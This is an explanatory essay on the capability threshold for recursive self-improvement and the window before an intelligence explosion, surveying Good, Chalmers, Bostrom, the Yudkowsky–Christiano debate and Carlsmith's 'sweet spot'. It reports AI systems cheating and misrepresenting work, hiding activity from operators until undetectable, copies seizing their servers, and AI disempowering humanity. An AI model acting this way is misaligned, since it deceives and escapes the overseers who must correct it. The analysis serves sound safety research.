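# The capability threshold for recursive self-improvement and the window before an intelligence explosion

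## What the threshold and the window are

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build still better ones. The systems may change themselves or make new models. If each round of improvement speeds up the next, AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case, in which years of advances would fit into months or less.

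Researchers ask how capable an AI system must be before it can build a better one, and what people can do before then. They ask the second question mainly because of alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers and users intend. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a misaligned system that helps build its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them. Larger jumps from one model to the next would also deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

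### Three early statements of a threshold

Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles (early nuclear reactors) in response to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. A neutron entering a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. On Lovelace's view, an idea put into a machine also dies away. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical too, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few are supercritical and turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

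The comparison leads to talk of a threshold because the outcome changes once each idea leads to more than one further idea. If every idea leads to 0.9 further ideas, one starting idea yields ten in all, counting itself, and the chain dies out. If every idea leads to 1.1, the chain never stops, and its fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred ideas. Turing described the passage as one of two "recitations tending to produce belief", and did not offer it as proof. It also concerns ideas leading to more ideas, which differs from machines designing machines.

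In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948), von Neumann imagined an automaton in a reservoir with many floating copies of about a dozen kinds of elementary part. One component reads an instruction and builds whatever it describes. Another copies the instruction, and a controller inserts the copy into the new machine. If the instruction describes the whole assembly, the assembly reproduces itself, and if it also describes another device, the assembly builds that too. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain level of complexity can probably make only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can make their equals or even their superiors. In lectures the following year, he wrote that above the critical size this process "can become explosive", a passage that lukeprog quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early thinking about AI risk.

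Von Neumann's automaton bears only a limited resemblance to an intelligence explosion. It needs a longer instruction to build a more complex product, and no part of it invents that instruction. According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann used his 1949 lectures to look for the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection, which requires no designer.

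In a 1965 passage that Ord quotes, the statistician I. J. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would have to build only the first such machine, but to do so they would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) writes that the later ones "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines".

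Good set the threshold very high, at a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual task. If his argument works, such a machine is sufficient for an explosion. The argument doesn't establish whether a machine that merely equals a good human engineer would be sufficient, and it doesn't rule out that a narrower machine that excels at AI research and little else would be. It also assumes that the machines can repeat the design step, as Ord notes, and that the gains do not shrink as they repeat it. In an earlier version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people have a machine that is "good enough", they can put it to work designing an even better one. He left open what level would be good enough, and that question has persisted since.

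### What building a successor involves

Good treated designing a machine as a single activity, but at an AI company in 2026 it involves a long series of tasks, and AI does some of them far better than others.

The chain starts when researchers form hypotheses about what might improve the next model, decide which to test, and divide scarce computing power among them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, counts these among the tasks of research scientists and assigns much of the remaining work to research engineers.

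Part of that work is collecting text and code, filtering it (often with another language model as judge), and, increasingly, generating new data. Teams also build reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of these. Engineers also write code to implement each research idea, look for bugs, and try to make everything run faster.

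Researchers then run experiments. They test most ideas on models much smaller than the one they mean to build, because testing every idea at full size would cost too much, and extrapolate from the results. Experiment compute is the computing power used for these tests. It is separate from training compute, which is used for the main training run, where developers fit the new model to the data they have prepared. Chan and colleagues report that this run can take three months or more, a delay that extra researchers cannot simply remove. Models have tended to become more capable with more training compute and with algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less computing power.

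After the main run, developers refine the model with further training, measure what it can do and look for faults. The results shape which ideas they choose next. Breakthroughs are rare. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own Claude models, describes the usual routine: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again".

Toner and colleagues divide the work of AI development into four levels. From lowest to highest, they are software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. AI has progressed from the lowest level up. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people are still much better at choosing the goals. An AI system can therefore be superhuman at much of the work and still be unable to produce a successor alone.

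### Assistance, full automation and self-sustaining acceleration

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from people using "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Anthropic uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Ord uses it for any amount of AI help, however small, including cases where the gains soon taper off. At least three levels need separate names.

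At the lowest level, AI assists research by doing some of the work while people do the rest. The usual measure is labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Overall AI progress speeds up by less, because researchers also have to wait for experiment compute and training runs. AI companies were well into this level by 2026.

At full automation, AI systems can do all the research needed to build a successor without human researchers. People might still raise the money, buy the chips and put up the buildings, and sources differ on how much of this counts as AI research and development.

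Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power. The threshold is the point where this begins. A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive doesn't count as self-sustaining acceleration, because it raises the pace only once.

AI systems can fully automate research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that AI systems do all the research at a company whose stock of computers stays fixed, and that in 12 months they find improvements that let the same computers do twice as much research. The workforce has in effect doubled, but the easy ideas are gone and the next doubling takes three times as much work, so it takes 18 months. If the pattern holds, the one after that takes 27 months, and progress keeps slowing even though no human researchers are holding it back. If each doubling had needed only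 one and a half times the work of the one before, the doublings would have taken 12 months, then 9, then less than 7, and the company would have crossed the threshold. Economists measure this balance with a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. Chan and colleagues explain that progress after full automation accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

Acceleration could also begin first. If people only choose research directions, a tenth of the original work, and AI does the rest almost instantly, research moves up to ten times as fast. If the next generation of AI takes over half of the remaining human work, the limit rises to twenty times with the same staff. Progress can keep speeding up as long as the human share keeps shrinking, even though people still do something essential. Anthropic considers this general kind of future the most likely, with gains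 compounding while people still set directions and judge results.

The obstacle is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If the tenth of the work that humans do never shrinks, research stops accelerating at ten times its old pace. Anthropic has already seen a small example of this bottleneck, in human code review, once Claude was writing most of the code. Toner and colleagues describe another possibility, which they call the expanding pie. Each advance creates new kinds of work that only people can do, so humans stay central however much AI takes over. Progress might still be very rapid in that case. The definition of full automation does not imply any of these outcomes, so evidence that AI can do a researcher's job is not enough to locate the threshold.

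### The window and the takeoff

The window opens when AI systems first become capable enough to be informative or helpful for alignment research, and it closes at the threshold, when self-sustaining acceleration begins. Takeoff is the period from then until AI is far beyond human ability.

An AI system is informative when researchers can study in it the faults they would need to prevent in a stronger one. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so researchers can already study such faults. A system is helpful when it does some of the research itself. In April 2026 Anthropic published a case in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. The window is therefore open by either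 test. Chan and colleagues judge that it has not yet closed, because productivity gains remain below the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

In 1959, Good argued that the window would probably be short, because no mechanical brain was likely to be really useful until it was near the critical size. Only "a very short transition period" would then separate a world with no very good machine from one with a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He also wanted the machines to aim to serve human beings, an early statement of the alignment problem.

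Good's guess depends on how far below the threshold AI becomes useful. That distance and the speed at which AI covers it determine the length of the window. AI used during the window can increase that speed, because a system that helps alignment researchers can usually also help build more capable models.

An intelligence explosion is a takeoff fast enough to compress years of progress into months. Takeoff need not be explosive, since acceleration could start gently or reach a limit after a few rounds. Ord emphasizes generation time, the time from one AI system to the successor it helps build.

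People may not be able to tell during the window how much of it remains. Toner and colleagues expect little data on the upper rungs of their ladder until shortly before full automation. They also found at their workshop that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau could each explain away the other's evidence. Acceleration might also begin out of public view, inside a company that uses its best models internally before releasing them.

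Four positions on the threshold and the window compete:

- The threshold lies near human level, and AI will cross it so quickly that there will be little time to work with systems just short of it.
- AI becomes useful for alignment research well before the threshold, which leaves an interval that people can put to use.
- No single level of intelligence marks the threshold, because its place depends on the whole research process, including computing power, data and the difficulty of finding new ideas.
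- Self-improvement fades, because each round of gains is too small or too costly to sustain the next.

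## The case that the threshold lies near human level and is crossed quickly

Proponents of a near-human threshold argue that an AI system roughly as good as people at designing AI would be enough to start self-sustaining acceleration, and that AI would then far surpass human ability within a short time. Good left open whether a machine short of ultraintelligence would be enough and whether the gains would last, and later writers tried to answer both questions.

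### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recast Good's passage as a formal argument about three levels of machine. "AI" in his usage is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

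- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each holds only "absent defeaters", Chalmers's term for disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention that keep intelligent systems from using their abilities. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

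He argues that human-level AI is possible because the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be either, because a more faithful simulation just reproduces the same mind. But people can nearly always improve a system they have programmed or trained, by using a better learning algorithm or training it more. A critic who denies this has to hold that the ability to build minds stops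 at exactly the human level, which Chalmers finds implausible.

Good's loop, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one, begins at AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans. Human level matters because humans design the first system in the chain. The argument depends mainly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems.

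Suppose the most intelligent human scores 100 and the first AI+ scores 110. If the thesis holds, every generation is 10 percent better than the one before. Chalmers also describes how it might fail, with a 10 percent gain leading to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on.

| Generation | Gains stay at 10 percent | Gains halve each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118 |
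| 5 | 161 | 121 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121 |

The machines pass a hundred times the human score in generation 49 if gains are steady, but if gains halve each generation, they stall about 21 percent above the human score. There is then no explosion, only a machine somewhat cleverer than anyone alive. In an intermediate case, where the gains run 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percent and fall to 1 percent by the tenth generation, the scores never stop rising but take about 620 generations to double. The first AI+ is identical in all these cases, so no one could tell from its arrival which sequence had begun.

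Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that a 10 percent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10 percent, and he points to the difference between Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of importance. The example shows that small differences between minds can produce large differences in what they build. It is weaker evidence about a long series of designers, each starting after its predecessors have taken the easier ideas.

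Scoring intelligence is a problem because there is no agreed unit, and the argument fails on some scales, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore restates it without general intelligence. This version needs only a capacity, perhaps programming skill, that increases the ability to create systems with more of it, and other important abilities that rise along with that capacity. Chalmers allows that the chain could then in principle start from a system well below human level overall, but he considers humans the clearest case of a designer able to start it.

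This argument leads to a fast takeoff only if the machines also run on hardware much faster than a brain. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later became the best-known defender of the fast view, imagined human-level AI systems whose computing speed doubles after every two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years. The first ten doublings take up all but about a day and a half of that time. If each doubling also raised intelligence by 10 percent, speed and intelligence would both pass any finite level within the four years. Physical law rules out such unlimited growth, as Chalmers says, and Yudkowsky later dropped the estimate. The calculation also assumes that every part of the cycle speeds up along with the thinking, including the factories that make the faster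 chips.

### Bostrom's formula and the crossover

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, put the question of speed into one expression:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the expression qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its parts, but it shows that progress can speed up either because more or better effort goes in or because the system becomes easier to improve.

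The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. Bostrom defines the crossover as the point at which the system begins to contribute more than the other two combined. A better system adds only a little to the total effort before the crossover, but afterwards nearly every gain in ability increases the effort toward the next gain.

Most useful tools are far from this point. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group guide to the book, considers what would happen if Google made its own search engine 10 percent faster. If employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback would be strong only if Google's products did almost all of its staff's work.

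Bostrom illustrates the crossover with a system whose capacity has been doubling every 18 months while people put in a constant effort, *c*. Constant effort can produce steady doublings only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence, *I*, rises, so he sets recalcitrance at 1/*I*, which gives a rate of improvement of *c* × *I*. If the system then adds effort equal to its own intelligence, the rate becomes (*c* + *I*) × *I*. At the crossover *I* equals *c*, so total effort is twice what people alone put in. The next doubling would take 9 months if effort stayed at that level, but it takes about 7.5 because effort keeps growing. The two after that take about 4.7 and 2.7 months. The system becomes a thousand times as capable just under 18 months after the crossover, and at 18 months the equation gives infinite intelligence.

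Much of this explosion comes from assuming that recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance stays constant, the same feedback produces doublings at a steady pace, which is the borderline case where *r* equals 1. Bostrom bases the falling curve on the past record of faster chips and better software, assuming that the effort behind it was roughly constant, which is doubtful. Chan and colleagues list computer hardware among the fields where researchers have needed substantially more labour to sustain the same rate of progress, so the problem was getting harder while the effort grew. Ord also finds that growth to infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent models based on economics suggest, and that some growth is faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity in finite time.

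Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, supposed instead that recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. A system twice as intelligent then puts twice the effort into a problem twice as hard, so its intelligence grows linearly. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two and the third takes four. Benthall wrongly claims that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discusses how people exhaust the easiest improvements first, and argues that a takeoff could be fast even with moderately rising recalcitrance if effort grew quickly enough. Benthall's example still shows that a system can pass the crossover, supply nearly all the effort, and never reach the threshold.

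Bostrom therefore needs reasons to think that recalcitrance is low near human level. He suggests that programmers might lack one key insight, and that finding it would take a system from below human level to far above. Or the system might have two parts, one for specialised tricks and one for general reasoning, and use whichever gives the better answer. If the specialised part scores 50 and the general part starts at 20 and gains 10 a year, an observer sees no progress for three years, and then the whole system starts to improve by 10 a year. People might also misjudge the scale of intelligence. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the "village idiot" and Einstein seem to humans like opposite ends of the range, but are almost the same point on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. A system that took decades to reach the bottom of the human range might pass the top within a month.

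A new system could also use some existing resources at once, which Bostrom calls overhangs. A human-level system that reads as fast as a computer could absorb the Library of Congress in a few weeks. If it needs little hardware, its owners could buy a thousand times as much.

*Superintelligence 6* includes the natural objection that developers would not leave such resources idle until their system reached human level. A machine that learns to read quickly will have read most of the internet while it is still fairly stupid. Events have borne this out for text: Chan and colleagues report that AI progress has relied heavily on internet data, and that the supply is on track to fall short of what the current pace needs after 2028. The objection applies with less force to computing power, because each improvement in efficiency lets the same chips run more copies. Bostrom himself concludes that a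 takeoff lasting minutes to years is more likely than one lasting decades, but does not exclude the slow one. (He counts takeoff from the moment a machine reaches human level, which may come before the threshold.)

### From seed AI to any sufficiently smart AI

Early on, Yudkowsky pictured this happening through a seed AI, which the LessWrong forum's entry *Seed AI* defines as an artificial general intelligence that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention. It would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach human level or beyond over many rounds of rewriting. Its designers would only have to get the starting conditions right.

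In this picture, the program needs to be good at improving itself and can be poor at most other tasks. Supporters saw this as a break with all earlier progress, because a seed AI would improve the mind that makes discoveries. People have made better tools and institutions for thousands of years, and these speed up further discovery, but the human brain has stayed much the same. Yudkowsky also thought that humans were bad programmers relative to their general intelligence, because evolution gave them specialized machinery for seeing but none for code, so a machine with specialized machinery for code might easily overtake them.

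Modern AI models instead acquire their abilities in training. These abilities lie in the settings of an enormous number of numerical values that nobody fully understands, rather than in lines of code that developers wrote and the model could read and tidy up. The systems that now write code learned to do so largely from human examples and with human tools.

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, restated the claim to take account of this. Soares argued that the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently smart AI system will soon improve so far that it leaves humans behind, not that people should expect a seed AI. He thinks recursive self-improvement is a good argument for that conclusion, but that AI could also outstrip humans in other ways. Ordinary training might carry a system past some level where its abilities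 jump, as he thinks natural selection did for the ancestors of humans. Soares considers self-improvement easier to start in a mind with a clean design than in a huge opaque model, and allows that it might play no important part until the most dangerous period is over.

If Soares is right, the window in which people can safely work with slightly weaker systems could close before any AI system can build its successor. Defenders of this view expect a jump partly because general methods tend to produce many abilities at once. A technique that produced a machine as good as human experts across astrophysics would probably also produce one as good as expert biochemists.

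The restatement is more robust than the seed AI story but harder to test. Someone who expected a small self-rewriting program could see that the field was building something else. Soares does not say at what level the jump comes or what would precede it, and he acknowledged that he had no narrow forecast of near-term progress.

### A new design with almost no warning

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, made a version of this argument that leaves even less time. He argued that large language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which made them capable quickly but keeps them from going far beyond existing human knowledge. He expects the dangerous systems to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer.

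Byrnes describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out nearly random and learns to handle vision, language and science. The instructions for building a brain must also fit in the genome, which is small. He infers that the core algorithm is simple enough for a modest group of researchers to find, perhaps while playing with toy models and posting their results online.

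A half-finished version of such an algorithm would look unimpressive beside a commercial language model, so few people would notice it. Once researchers had the main idea, they could look for missing details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers that describe the brain's other methods. The finished algorithm would not need separate engineering for each occupation, just as billions of people with the same basic brain design can learn different jobs. Byrnes guesses that one gaming computer's graphics chip would be roughly enough to train and run a system with human ability and speed. If so, existing data centres could run vast numbers of these systems from the start.

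In this scenario, very little research separates a system that seems irrelevant from a superhuman one. Alignment researchers would have had years to study language models but almost no time to study the new kind of system, so the long window they appeared to have would help only if their results carried over to it.

Critics answer that an incomplete version of a much better method should already be worth a lot of money, so companies would find it early and improve it in visible steps. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. His examples of ideas that people could have had years earlier include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Of these, only the chain reaction also has a sharp threshold, and the other two show only that good ideas can go unnoticed.

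His claim about a ceiling is also weaker now. Chan and colleagues point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from models that learn from whether their own attempts succeed, rather than from imitation. That does not refute the rest of the argument, because a better design could exist even if language models have no ceiling. Language models that do AI research might discover it.

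### Why copies and speed could make human level enough

Defenders of the near-human threshold argue that once a machine is as good as one researcher, a company can run many copies of it at once. A single copy would add little to a company that employs thousands, but many copies could add much more.

Bostrom lists differences between human and digital minds. A person takes decades to train, while a developer can copy a finished program onto as much hardware as is available, and every copy starts with all the original's skills. Copies could share what they learn, so that each of a billion might know everything that any of them found out in the past hour. They might also share a goal, and so avoid much of the friction in human organisations. They could think faster too. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, though that ratio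 doesn't directly measure the difference in speed of thought.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. They count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one after another. OpenAI alone, they calculate, has enough computing power for running models to generate around 10¹³ tokens a day. To find out how many tokens a day of research takes, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks, where models produced 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Hence:

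10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That gives a workforce of 20 million. The estimate of tokens per researcher-day could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the workforce could be anywhere from 2 million (at 5 × 10⁶ tokens) to 200 million (at 5 × 10⁴).

The estimate assumes that AI systems at the level of expert researchers will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. They might need more, because a more capable model might be larger or have to think for longer before each step. But even if they needed a hundred times as much, the central figure would still be 200,000. The estimate also assumes that all the computing power is available for research, with none left for paying customers.

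The automated workforce would also grow. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. They write that at the current pace of efficiency gains, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

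The best reason to place the threshold near human level is that copying a system multiplies whatever ability it already has. Millions of assistants that can't complete a project may add little, and Chan and colleagues suggest that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Once a modest gain in ability makes the system as good as the best human researchers, copying it adds millions of experts, none of which needs to be smarter than the smartest human.

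However, 20 million researcher-equivalents would not do 20 million times as much useful work as one researcher. Chan and colleagues warn that additional researchers may duplicate one another's efforts and may struggle to divide the most valuable work into parts that can be done in parallel. Copies of a single model could be especially prone to duplication, because they are likely to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. If research output grew with the square root of the number of researchers, a company that went from 2,000 people to 20 million copies would have 10,000 times the workforce and 100 times the output, provided that it had enough compute to test the copies' ideas.

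## The case for a usable interval before the threshold

People who expect a usable interval compare an AI system with the whole research community that built it, rather than with one good researcher, as people who expect a quick crossing do. Thousands of people set the pace of AI research, each using the others' tools and results, so a system that matches one of them adds roughly one person's work. AI systems would have to contribute about as much as everyone else combined to double the field's pace, and they could be useful long before that.

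Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is the best-known defender of this view. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated in writing when AI would overtake human researchers. Christiano expected this to happen when AI was improving AI about as fast as people were. He saw no reason why AI would first have to be able to double its own ability in ten seconds.

Suppose that people produce 100 units of AI progress a year. AI systems add 1 unit in the first year and double their contribution every year, roughly the rate Christiano guessed. In the fourth year they add 8 units, and few outsiders would notice the difference. In the seventh year they add 64, and in the eighth they add 128, which is more than people produce. Alignment researchers would have had AI systems to study and use throughout. Progress would still accelerate quickly at the end. Christiano thought that once AI had made the field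 twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If that pattern held, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year.

He allowed for one kind of jump. If people refused to use AI for research, or could not for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then began using it, the accumulated gains would come all at once.

Copying complicates the comparison, because a company with one researcher-level system can soon run a great many copies of it. But the company can copy weaker systems too, so it should get a large amount of help from them before it has a researcher-level system, unless such help adds up to very little in any quantity.

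A second reason for expecting an interval is that humans are generally intelligent and have not redesigned their own brains. They take stimulants, practise memory techniques and go to school, all with modest results. But adding 80 percent more neurons to each column of a person's cortex would take decades of bioengineering, while an AI system could try adding 80 percent more units to each layer of a neural network as soon as it had the computing power. Yudkowsky makes the same objection, noting that people have no documented access to their own source code and can't branch off a copy of themselves to experiment on. However, being able to read the numbers inside a modern AI model is not enough to know which ones to change. The human case shows that a mind can be general without being able to rebuild itself, but it is poor evidence about how far apart those two abilities are in software.

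### Mediocre self-improvers before great ones

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. Developers try to make each system as useful as they can, and if a great self-improver would be enormously valuable, a worse one would be valuable too, so somebody should already have built it. If a company finds it worthwhile to raise some sum to train an AI system that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier for a less powerful system that would still transform the world, and earned huge profits for those six months.

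Christiano expected the effects to show up in the whole economy, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent a doubling takes more than two decades. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

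Yudkowsky thinks the argument goes wrong in assuming that a slightly worse design has a slightly smaller effect. He says a nearly critical nuclear pile existed only an hour before the first critical one. As with Turing's chains of ideas, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, but can grow without limit at 1.001. Yudkowsky therefore expects the mediocre self-improver to precede the great one by a month, or possibly an hour. He also points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions.

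An AI system's behaviour could also change suddenly, even if its ability rose smoothly. In Yudkowsky's example, a system that could hide only 95 percent of its activity would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but it would act once it was sure it could hide everything.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile shows that the outcome changes when the multiplication factor passes 1, but not that the change would be abrupt. The reaction in a pile just above 1 grows quickly only because a generation of neutrons lasts a small fraction of a second. If a generation of AI took three months and each one made progress 1.001 times as fast as the one before, the pace would take more than 170 years to double. An abrupt crossing would require the factor to keep rising well past 1 in a short time, or the generations to become very short. Either might happen, but the comparison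 gives no reason to expect it.

Christiano went further in a 2022 reply to Soares. He expected the factor to exceed 1 well before takeoff became dramatic, while progress was accelerating but still slow by human standards. If so, AI could cross the threshold without anyone noticing, and people would still have some time to work with the systems that had crossed it. He also asked why AI should be so much better at AI research than at other skilled work. He thought AI was improving at coding much as it was in other areas, and would probably reach human level in all of them at around the same time.

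Events since the debate favour Christiano's view that AI would be moderately useful to AI researchers for some time before it could greatly improve itself. In 2021 he and Yudkowsky disagreed about Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano said it was not yet useful and predicted that a succession of gradually better assistants would speed up coding "very significantly" before any takeoff. By 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that argues against a fast takeoff, described AI tools as abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs. AI has therefore been moderately useful to AI researchers for much longer than a month without a great self-improver following. This is evidence against the shortest of Yudkowsky's intervals, though he offered his scenarios as possibilities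 that Christiano had failed to rule out. A new design of the kind Byrnes expects might still skip the mediocre stage.

### Whether human-level AI would be safe to work with

Time before the threshold is of little use if the AI systems of that period are already too dangerous to work with. Udell's *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* (2022) describes a disagreement about this danger in a scenario where larger models and more computing power improve AI only slowly. AI would then stay at roughly human level for some time, below what it would need to sustain its own improvement. One side regards such systems as a "relatively safe firehose of alignment data". In this view, researchers could run and observe them to learn how to make later systems safe. The other side thinks these systems could kill everyone.

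Udell believes the answer depends largely on how dangerous a colony of emulated humans (computer simulations of human brains) would be. Copies of one person might cooperate unusually well, and they could test drugs and brain surgery on one another. Yudkowsky thinks emulated geniuses could "very likely" improve themselves in this way until they passed the threshold. Udell adds that they might not need to, because many fast virtual laboratories could probably develop technology capable of ending the world, provided the colony first took control of its servers. Running those copies might also take much less computing power than training a more capable successor.

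One commenter replied that Udell was no longer describing human-level AI, because a system equivalent to all of humanity with perfect coordination is a superintelligence. The commenter suggested that AI might instead spend decades at human intelligence but fifty times slower than a person. More copies would then help only a little, since they cannot speed up a line of thought in which each step depends on the one before. But language models already write much faster than people, and Chan and colleagues' estimates imply that a large company could run millions of researcher-equivalents, so fast copies are the more realistic assumption. The claims that copies would coordinate perfectly and could seize their servers are weaker. Another commenter expected early systems to be less inclined than humans to make long-term plans for gaining power, because human evolution strongly favoured such planning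 and AI training may not.

The phrase "human-level AI is safe" also combines two claims. One is that people, given enough time, can understand what the system is doing and so correct it in training. The other is that even a badly behaved system could do no more harm than a human could. Fast copies of the system mostly invalidate the second claim. They weaken the first less, because a person could still follow each step of a copy's work, although nobody could read all of it. The safety of the interval therefore depends on how much of the work people check and how well they confine the systems.

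### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) defines a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to do the work, but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Safety here includes alignment research, measuring and forecasting risk, and the ability to hold back AI development when it becomes dangerous.

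Better cybersecurity and better monitoring of AI activity would raise the upper edge of the interval, because a system would have to be more capable to overcome them. AI could help build these defences. The lower edge may differ from task to task. For example, AI might be able to help governments negotiate an agreement before it can do much original alignment research.

Carlsmith calls the capability range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AI systems in this range could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. The danger is greater if a few systems could succeed easily than if a great many would have to coordinate.

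The edges of the sweet spot don't have to line up with the threshold, because they mark what AI could do to people or for them, while the threshold concerns the pace of AI progress. Carlsmith thinks systems in the sweet spot could probably drive rapid AI progress if someone used them for that. The threshold might then lie inside the sweet spot, and a company could start a self-sustaining acceleration with systems it could still contain. It would leave the sweet spot soon afterwards. Alternatively, AI might reach the upper edge before the threshold. In a passage Udell quotes, Soares suggests that a complicated, untidy AI mind might work out a technology that could kill everyone before it understood itself well enough to improve. Working with the system would then no longer be safe, even though the threshold was still some way off.

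Carlsmith also worries that the sweet spot could open only after acceleration has begun, because AI might learn to automate research on AI capabilities much earlier than the work that safety needs. He also takes seriously the view that there is no sweet spot, because any AI able to transform safety would already be able to disempower humanity. Or one may exist, but AI may pass through it too quickly for anybody to use it.

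If a sweet spot does exist, it is an attractive place to slow down. A year's pause there would allow a year of work by very capable AI systems, which an earlier pause would not, and a later pause would mean living with systems that could take over. Carlsmith does not regard this as decisive. Early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving governments and companies practice, and people have good reason to doubt a company that races ahead while promising to stop at the last moment. A commenter on the essay added that developers differ in what they can safely handle, so a careful company might be in its sweet spot while a careless one with equally capable systems was already beyond it.

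### Whether AI would choose to improve itself

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system able to improve itself might decline to, which would extend the interval beyond the point when AI gains that ability. Salib, a law professor, uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

He starts from the standard reasons for people to fear advanced AI: a very capable system could have any goal, almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources, and nobody knows how to make a more capable system share its maker's aims. These reasons apply equally when the maker is an AI.

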